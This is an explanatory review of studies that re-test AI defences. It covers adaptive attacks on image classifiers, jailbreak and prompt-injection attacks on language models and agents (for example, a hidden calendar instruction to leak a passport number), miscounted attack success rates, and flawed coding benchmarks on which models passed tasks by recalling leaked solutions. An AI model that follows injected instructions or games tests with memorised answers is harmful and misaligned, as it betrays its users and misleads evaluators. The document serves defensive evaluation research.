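Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea, and got past all of them at least partly.

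The table gives examples from both studies, as the share of images handled correctly under attack.

| Defence | Re-test | Authors' figure | Re-tested figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser pixel code, plus training on attacked images | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Training on attacks made for an earlier model | 2018 | 16% | 15% |
| Several models trained to differ from each other | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
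| Several models combined by an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Blending the input with other images | 2020 | About 57% | 44% |
| A separate attack detector for each label | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Even some of the smaller gaps remove nearly all of the defence's benefit. The classifier in the blending row scored 42.5% without any blending, so the defence added only one or two points instead of the 15 or so it had seemed to add.

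A weak in-house attack can also damage the defence. Training on attacked images gives a classifier about 50% accuracy under the limits used for the first row. Adding the coarser pixel code reduced this to 30%, because the classifier had trained against the weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Why the authors' own attacks missed so much

The re-test of the defence made of several differing models shows the process in detail, because Tramèr and colleagues improved their attack one step at a time. The main attacks in the original evaluation had run for only ten rounds.

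| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Authors' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 rounds | 20% |
| 250 rounds | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack, repeated | 0% |

The attack in the last row did not exist when the original paper came out, but it accounts for only 7 of the 48 points. Changing the settings of an attack already used in the original paper would have revealed the other 41.

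In other cases, the attack was aimed at the wrong goal. Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence with a detector for each label to survive, and wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right". In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label. An attacker only has to fool that classifier and the detector for the label it picks, but the paper's own attack also targeted the other detectors. A better-aimed attack cut this version's accuracy from 30% to 11%. In a second version, the one in the first table, the detectors pick the label. The paper's attack on this version had a similar flaw, and a better one cut the accuracy from 55% to 37%.

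Mistakes in code mattered too. One team's attack left out a standard step, which made it much weaker against confident predictions. The defence used the same code to decide whether an image was suspicious, and Tramèr and colleagues think it would probably have worked better with the step included. The defence's team replied that the omission was deliberate. Either way, wanting a good score doesn't explain the omission, because it probably weakened the defence as well.

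Defence authors also reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers encouraged this by publishing only the attack that finally worked and omitting the failed attempts and the reasoning. The team's own attacks were consistently simpler than the defence authors' attacks, which made it easier to see why an attempt had failed.

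### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. The team chose recent, well-known defences that covered four approaches: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

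Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. In the re-test, the rate was above 90% for most of the defences. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let 71% of attacks through. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they didn't test each one on the same tasks.

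Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, offers one of the clearest comparisons between published and re-tested results. Its paper reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, while attacks in the re-test succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The re-testers got that lower figure themselves by running AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so it reflects the weakness of those attacks rather than how hard the developers tried to break their own defences.

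A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can therefore give nearly perfect scores to systems that a determined attacker almost always beats. Florian Tramèr, one of the re-testers, had helped create AgentDojo, so the finding was partly about his own benchmark.

MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent twice and compares its actions. An automated search that could try attacks against MELON, but had no information about how it worked, succeeded 76% of the time. Given the MELON paper and full knowledge of the code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. In this case, most of the attacker's success came from being able to try an attack, see the result and try again, and less came from knowing how the defence worked.

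The team also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the people because a case counted as broken if any of them broke it, but it also shows that a large group of people may break a defence that an automated attack could not.

### Google's attacks on its own model

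Developers can also run adaptive attacks themselves. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Gemini models. In the main comparison, an agent reads a calendar entry containing hidden instructions to leak the user's passport number. The team added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, including both published methods and its own.

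It used three automated attack methods, first preparing the attacks on the undefended model and then tuning them against each defence. The table gives the success rate of the best attack.

| Defence | Attacks prepared without the defence | Attacks tuned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers in untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
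| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier comparing the answer with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier comparing the answer with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Tuning the attacks raised their success rate against six defences and lowered it against two. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker confusing feedback without being safer, as the image defences did by disrupting the gradient. An evaluator who ran only the tuned attacks would have reported a 14.8% attack success rate for a defence that another attack beat 68.2% of the time. Because a worst-case score depends on the best attack found, evaluators need to run both kinds.

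The markers in the second row are a method called Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues also re-tested as one of three prompt-based defences. In their re-test, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, whereas Google's attacks succeeded 75.2% of the time before any tuning against the defence. The models and tasks differed, but so did the attacks, since Google had already optimised its own against an undefended Gemini. The term "non-adaptive attack" can therefore cover very different tests.

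Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On 1,799 prompts prepared against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. With new attacks tuned against Gemini 2.5, the highest success rate was 53.6% when the agent read emails and 94.6% when it read calendar entries. The task sets aren't identical, so the 18% and 94.6% rates aren't directly comparable. Still, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

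Two of the eight defences held up fairly well. The classifier that compares the answer with the user's request let through at most 3% of attacks, and adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that both defences probably suit this simple test, in which an attack needs only one forbidden action, and may do worse on longer tests. The warning, which tells the model not to reveal private information, could also stop it from sharing information the user wants shared.

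### Skill, time, later attacks or motive

An outsider might find more flaws in a defence than its author did because the outsider is better at attacking, has more time, or has tools that didn't exist earlier. The author might also have stopped searching because they liked the result. The re-tests can distinguish between some of these explanations.

Tools developed after the defences were published explain part of the gap in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues developed a new way to approximate gradients, but much less of it in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues say the tools they needed were already well known, and the step-by-step figures support this in the one case where a later attack played a part. The 2025 re-test is harder to judge. Nasr and colleagues say they used existing ideas, but a 2025 system from Google inspired their automated search, and researchers who published defences in 2024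 couldn't have used it.

Lack of skill is well documented in the papers and the code, where anyone can check the bugs, the badly chosen goals and the attacks stopped after ten rounds. The outsiders were also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three outside re-tests and Florian Tramèr on two, so the studies compare ordinary authors with some of the most experienced attackers in the field. A re-test by an average outsider would probably find a smaller gap.

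None of the studies held time constant. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how hard it was to break. Some of the gap they found may therefore reflect computing power that the original teams didn't have.

The studies can't show why a team stopped its attack early, because the published results look the same whatever the reason. For example, the defence that used an error-correcting code kept nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could make changes so large that any classifier should fail, which suggests that the attack was broken. The team presented the graph of these results as evidence of robustness. They may have wanted the defence to be robust, or they may not have known how to read the graph.

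Google's report shows that a developer can find serious weaknesses in its own model and publish them. This is evidence against the idea that people always miss the flaws in their own work. But the team was hardly typical of researchers who publish defences, because its job was to attack, and half of its fourteen members later worked on the re-test by Nasr and colleagues.

A better test would have several equally skilled authors attack their own defence and each other's, with the same tools and hours. That would rule out differences in skill, time and tools as explanations, leaving only reluctance and blind spots to distinguish.

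### What the re-testers stand to gain

Re-testers have interests too. Since an attack paper needs successful breaks, a re-tester might choose weak targets or leave out the ones that survive.

The 2018 study left the least room for choosing which defences to test, because it drew its list from one conference and one type of claim. It also reported that two defences withstood its attacks. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had developed one of them, and Mądry had commented on a draft of the re-test. His involvement doesn't make the result wrong, and others could check it because his team had released its code.

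Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences individually. Each had to have been accepted at one of the three conferences and have a clear central idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They state that they reported every defence they initially selected, whatever the result. Before publication, they sent their findings to the teams behind the defences. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

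Those are good safeguards, but the choice of targets wasn't completely separate from the results. According to the paper, the team picked a second defence built from several models because the first such defence had not been robust, then a third that took a different approach after both had failed, to see whether a better version would hold. But adding more examples from a family that has already failed can make failure look more common than it is. If the thirteen defences had been a random sample, breaking all of them would put the share of breakable defences above 79% with 95% confidence. They weren't, so the study is better evidence that peer review and an author's own adaptive attack don't guarantee robustness than of how often defences fail.

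Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences for variety, which gave them more freedom over what to include. Five of them had helped design CaMeL, which puts safeguards around the model instead of trying to make the model itself resistant, and CaMeL was not among the twelve. There may be a good reason for that, since it works differently from the others, but a re-test by people with no defence of their own would be more convincing. However, the twelve did include a Google product, although many of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and StruQ, which one of the re-testers had co-written. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case.

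It is easier to catch exaggeration in a claim to have broken a defence than in a claim that the defence works. Re-testers who report a break can share the inputs that fooled the system, as Tramèr and colleagues offered to do. A defence's developers have no equivalent way to show that no such inputs exist.

### Rules for testing your own defence

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turned the experience of earlier failures into checks that authors can run on their own attacks. Ian Goodfellow, one of its writers, had co-written the defence with the coarser pixel code. The guide quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that researchers must not fool themselves and are the easiest people for them to fool. It adds that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. Several of the checks look for such errors:

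- Double the number of rounds. If the attack succeeds more often, it hadn't finished.
- Let the attacker make much larger changes. Success should rise, and eventually reach 100%.
- Compare attackers with full access to the model with those who have less. Full access should help.
- Use attacks that work in different ways, since near-copies tend to fail together.
- Remove parts of the defence and confirm that the attack beats what is left.

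The guide also recommends that authors release their code and the exact model they tested, so that others can look for what they missed. It repeatedly warns against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known at the time didn't satisfy all of them.

These checks would have exposed several of the failures in the 2020 re-test. Running more rounds of the attack would have revealed the weakness of the defence that used differing models. The error-correcting code defence kept nearly 40% accuracy under enormous changes to the input, which was a warning sign. So was the original evaluation of a speech recognition defence, where the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could distort the sound.

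Practice seems to have improved. Four of the nine defences in the 2018 study had complete public code, while code for all thirteen in the 2020 study was either public or supplied on request. Tramèr and colleagues credit guidelines and community efforts for better evaluations, though three of the four researchers had helped write the 2019 guide. Adaptive attacks were also becoming more common before the guide appeared, so it can't explain all of the improvement.

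The quality of those attacks improved less. Five of the thirteen papers date from 2020, the year after the guide. Two contained no explicit adaptive attack. The third paper's attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were never repeated, and the fourth's adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence. Only the fifth, which used a detector for each label, came close to following the guide, and its defence also lost accuracy in the re-test. Authors seem to have learned that they should report an adaptive attack before they knew how to make a good one.

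Nasr and colleagues judge the adaptive testing of language-model defences to be worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. Many authors run a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or a general-purpose attack with a small budget. This is partly because automated attacks on text are slower and less reliable than attacks on images, and some of the 2019 checks have no obvious equivalent for text. For example, there is no natural scale for how much an attacker has changed a request.

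Nasr and colleagues advise academic authors to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and to make it easy for others to try. They also ask researchers not to treat the attacks in their paper as a target. Tramèr and colleagues had given the reason five years earlier: for any particular attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still weak against others.

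## How attack successes get miscounted

Outside re-tests find attacks that a defence's developers missed, but the opposite error is to count attacks that did no harm. Researchers who publish attacks have the most to gain from this error. An attack success rate can rise without the attack getting any better, because it also depends on what counts as a success, who judges the answers, which requests are in the test and how many tries each one gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists all of these among the details that other researchers need to check a published rate.

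### Answers that are no use to an attacker

By early 2024, many papers claimed success rates near 100% for new jailbreaks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper showed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb, but the full answers contained nothing that anyone could act on.

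Many judges at the time counted any answer that didn't refuse. Souly and colleagues built one that also asks whether the answer would help. A language model follows a scoring guide and calculates

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An enthusiastic but empty answer scores close to zero.

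To compare judges, the team paid five people to rate how well the jailbreak had worked in each of 1,361 answers, and took the median rating. The table shows how far some of the judges' scores were from the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares how people and judges ranked the attacks, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
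|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases that signal a refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the chatbot refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| Judge from PAIR, an attack paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Judge from HarmBench, another benchmark | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search exaggerated the attacks' success and, more seriously, tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues traced the misranking to a side effect of jailbreaks, which can make a model's answers worse. When they applied the attacks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, its answers got worse. Applying the attacks to ordinary exam questions also lowered GPT-4o's marks. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to damage the answers most.

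The team then scored 37 jailbreaks with its own judge. The results were usually well below those in the original papers, and only two of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. Overcounting doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4o was newer than the models in many of the original papers, and an average score is a stricter measure than a success rate. If every answer is half useful, the average score is 0.5, but the success rate is 100% when the pass mark is 0.5.

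Choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the score on GPT-4o to 0.95. So although the claims for individual attacks were often exaggerated, the models were easy to break.

Souly and colleagues had a stake in this comparison because they tested their own judge on requests from their own benchmark. The result is more credible because HarmBench's judge, which came from a different team, did almost as well. Usefulness is also the wrong rule for some harms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that instructions may need to be correct to be dangerous, whereas a harassing message can do harm just by existing.

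### Which requests are in the test

Some safety benchmarks count a chatbot's answer to a harmless question as a failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of jailbreaks, including a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. The original study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in that category and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

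Evaluators can also spot such requests without a jailbreak. The chatbots in that study answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests when asked plainly. A reader should look at the requests before concluding that the chatbots were very unsafe.

Duplicate requests can also skew scores. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, asked how to make a bomb, so a chatbot's handling of that one topic determines about 5% of its score.

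An attack's overall success rate also depends on how evaluators average the results. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of 80 requests about fraud and 50% of 20 requests about weapons. The average over requests is 18%, and the average over the two categories is 30%. Either is defensible, but researchers have to report which one they used.

### How many tries each request gets

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If it works on 5% of independent tries, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is

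$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

If an attack works 5% of the time on a single try, an evaluator who allows ten tries and counts any success will report a 40% success rate. With 50 tries, the reported rate is 92%.

This assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. The average can hide very different patterns:

| Where the 5% comes from | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 5% of the time | 5% | 40% |
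| Half the requests work 10% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 33% |
| Five requests in 100 always work, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

Converting a one-try success rate into a ten-try rate requires knowing how the successes were distributed across attempts, so readers can't correct for the number of tries if a paper reports only the average.

Real attackers can try again, so a worst-case score should allow for many tries. But it is a mistake to compare one attack's results over ten tries with another attack's results from a single try.

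### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

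One paper introduced an attack that changes a chatbot's sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. The paper reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established attack that adds a computed string of characters to the request. But the new attack collected 392 answers per request (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the established attack got one answer per request. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

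Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 tries too, using strings it had already produced during its search. Their criticism shows only that the published figures can't establish which attack is better.

They also repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 tries at each setting. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. Extra randomness made some requests less likely to work and gave a small chance to others that had almost none. As in the table above, this barely changed the average, but over many tries the small chances led to successes.

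In a third test, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using very random sampling and no jailbreak. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, and some of the 83% may be false alarms. Even so, a new attack hasn't been shown to have any effect unless it clearly beats repeating the plain request.

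### Judges that fail on attacked answers

Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, a judge can make two equally safe chatbots look different. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. On average,

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. The judge flags 90% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. It flags 76% and 16% of the second chatbot's, so the measured rate is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use figures like these to argue that evaluators should report a judge's errors separately for each chatbot and each attack, since overall accuracy can hide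 differences in those errors.

False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a judge flags 2% of harmless answers, an attack's measured success rate will be 18% after ten independent tries and 87% after a hundred, even if the chatbot never says anything harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that attack successes get miscounted in practice. It reports 6,642 human labels for answers that four models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the team corrected for harmless answers judged harmful. Four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because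 sometimes almost all of them made the same mistake.

The headline result describes performance on difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labels therefore can't show which harmful answers the StrongREJECT judge missed, so the correction can only lower success rates. The paper also reports that 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 78%, were really harmful, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. If the count is right, most of the flagged answers in this sample were false alarms, even though the StrongREJECT judge had agreed well with people in 2024.

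### Crediting a filter with the model's refusals

Scoring choices can also make a defence look better than it is. Many companies put a guardrail, or filter, in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. If the chatbot then refuses most attacks, the filter tends to get the credit, although the model might have refused anyway. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. When the filter blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could count those messages and then look for refusals among the remaining answers.

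The table shows tests of one text filter with two models, using 100 requests in each test. In the last two rows, the attacker had disguised the requests.

| What the filter reads | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
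| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Evaluators can accidentally give a filter the plain request, which the benchmark stores next to the disguised version but which the filter would never receive in real use. Doing so cut the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that writes a description of any attached image and uses it to recheck the answer. This defence appeared to lower attack success by 8 to 38 percentage points when it had access to the plain request, but it had no statistically significant effect when it had only the disguised one.

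Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't show how much harm a filter prevents. In one test, the filter blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests, but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48, so most of the blocked requests would probably have failed without it.

Zhang and colleagues blame the software rather than careless evaluators. The published code for the image-checking defence has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. They checked four other testing programs and a benchmark for the same weakness, and several of these stored prompts in a way that made the mistake easy. They found no published result that the mistake had inflated. The demonstrated case is their own experiment, which shows a risk but not a widespread error.

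### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Contributors to the MLCommons benchmark, who come from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm, universities and research institutes, use attacks that other people have already described. They tried several settings for each attack and kept those with the highest success rates on three models, so the benchmark still favours strong attacks. One of those three models, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, was also among the eight in the final test. Maple and colleagues disclosed the overlap and warned that it may have made that model look worse.

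To validate its automated judge, the team collected human labels for 859 answers. Nine people labelled 40 of them and largely agreed on whether each answer was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less about whether an answer treated harm as acceptable (0.54) or helped someone to cause it (0.63). One person labelled the other 819. The team also used these labels to choose the judge, so the published error rates are probably somewhat too low. The labels don't cover two attacks the team added to the benchmark later.

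The judge's high rate of false alarms is partly deliberate, because Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss as little harm as possible.

MLCommons calls the fall in safe answers under attack the Resilience Gap. The gap averaged 7.57 points overall, but about 21 points for the three smaller models and only 3.3 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The three models with negative gaps were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

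A judge that makes the same errors with and without attacks can't produce a negative gap on average. The earlier formula shows why:

$$\text{measured gap} = (t-f)\times\text{true gap}$$

Such errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it, as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. A negative gap must therefore come from chance, a real improvement under attack, or a judge whose errors change when the answers do.

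A judge's error rates could easily change enough under attack to hide a real increase in harmful answers. Suppose attacks double a chatbot's true rate of harmful answers from 5% to 10%. If the judge flags 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless answers to plain requests, the measured rate is 14%. If it flags only 50% and 5% under attack, perhaps because it can't read disguised answers, the measured rate falls to 9.5%, and the chatbot appears safer under attack.

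The choice of requests may have added to the problem. MLCommons used its judge to screen about 12,000 candidates and kept only requests for which at least two of twelve models had given a flagged answer. Some of those flags were presumably false alarms, and the same requests could trigger them again in the plain condition. Human reviewers could help test this by relabeling the plain and attacked answers of the three models with negative gaps. There are 792 plain answers alone, so the work would be substantial but feasible.

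Results for single types of harm need even more caution. Violent crime had the largest gap, with unsafe answers rising from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 requests and eight models, the first figure represents just three answers.

Maple and colleagues argue that the choice of models, requests, attacks, judge and metric shapes the evidence, so MLCommons needs to govern changes to all of them. They plan to measure the judge's errors at every release. They also keep the scoring guide separate from the rule that turns ratings into a verdict, so that MLCommons can change a threshold without rewriting the guide. Developers got 14 days' notice before publication and could keep a model's name out only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, which no licence did. These are useful limits on a tested company's influence, but Maple and colleagues don't specify who approves a change to the benchmark, or whether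 members whose models are tested take part in the decision.

### Incentives or ordinary error

Most of the miscounting has technical causes that would affect even an evaluator with no stake in the result. Searches for refusal phrases overcount successes because jailbreaks produce bad answers that aren't refusals. The filter gets too much credit because a field is missing from the code. Souly and colleagues attribute the exaggeration in attack papers to the lack of a good shared benchmark, which left each team to make its own.

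Attackers' incentive to inflate their own results also poorly explains which judges overcount. In the StrongREJECT comparison, the phrase search overestimated attack success the most, and it came from a paper that proposed a defence. The judge from the PAIR attack paper overestimated it much less. Defence researchers can benefit from overcounting too, since a high success rate against the undefended model leaves more room for improvement.

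*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt 30 published attacks and got success rates averaging 0.26 points higher than the original ones. Sixteen were higher and fourteen lower, with differences ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. If authors often exaggerated their results, the rebuilt attacks should have fallen short more often. However, a rebuilt attack can repeat the original's scoring mistakes, so close agreement doesn't show that the successes were real. MLCommons couldn't reproduce some published rates, and Maple and colleagues point to different definitions of success, different settings and newer models.

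The comparison of 392 tries with one looks more like the result of an incentive, because the authors gave the extra tries to their own attack. But they described the procedure openly enough for others to find the problem, and they designed the attack to use many answers.

Incentives probably have more influence over which errors go uncorrected. A researcher whose attack scores 10% will read the answers to find out what went wrong, and may discover that the judge is missing successes, while one whose attack scores 90% has less reason to check. Even if both start with equally bad judges and nobody is dishonest, the published errors will tend to overstate success rates. No study in this area has measured how much of the overcounting arises this way. To start measuring it, outsiders could relabel random samples of flagged and unflagged answers from attack and defence papers, and compare the direction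 of the errors.

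## Cases in which benchmark owners exposed flaws in their own tests

Outsiders found most of the errors described so far. A few organisations have also published flaws in tests they built or recommended, and four cases from 2026 are well documented. Three concern SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which test programming, and FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics. The fourth concerns METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents and estimates their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete.

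| Test | Who built it | Who published the flaw | When | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with the authors of SWE-bench | OpenAI | 18 months after release | OpenAI stopped reporting them |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI, a data company | OpenAI | 5 months after recommending the test | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | Epoch AI | About 18 months after release | They rose |
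| Time horizon | METR | METR | About a year after release | Recent models' figures fell by up to 20% |

All four tests measure capability, so none can show whether a model behaves safely. All except FrontierMath still inform judgements about safety, because an agent that can do long technical tasks on its own could do more damage.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. Those tests come from the project's own fix, and some check things the report never mentioned. One task required a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

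OpenAI had a safety reason to repair SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists it among several tests that track the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because it sells models that are compared on the test.

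Together with SWE-bench's authors, OpenAI recruited 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set had more easy tasks, which explains some of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original test had probably understated models' abilities.

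By early 2026, progress on the repaired test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, although three reviewers had approved each one in 2024.

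That percentage applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to be unfair. The audit didn't cover the other 362. The flawed problems number about 82, so at least 16% of the full test was flawed. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading model was already within three points of that.

But models pass some of the unfair problems because they have seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests demanded a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI published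 examples but no count for each model, so readers can't tell which company gained most from the leaks.

An audit of failed solutions is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it is unlikely to find solutions that passed and shouldn't have. In March 2026, METR looked at passing solutions and found that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of those written by recent agents. Maintainers can turn down working code for reasons such as style, so these solutions weren't necessarily wrong. Still, the result suggests that the score also overstates what agents can do in practice.

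### Endorsing SWE-bench Pro and taking it back

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked solutions and found fewer than in Verified, but it published no audit of whether the benchmark's tests were fair. It did that audit later, and in July 2026 it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which retracted the recommendation.

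An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then examined those tasks in two separate reviews. In one, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

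Over eight months, the best score on these tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, such as tests that were too strict or instructions that left out a requirement, which the model may have guessed or remembered.

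The flaws both raised and lowered the score, so subtraction alone can't correct the 80.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that errors like these can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

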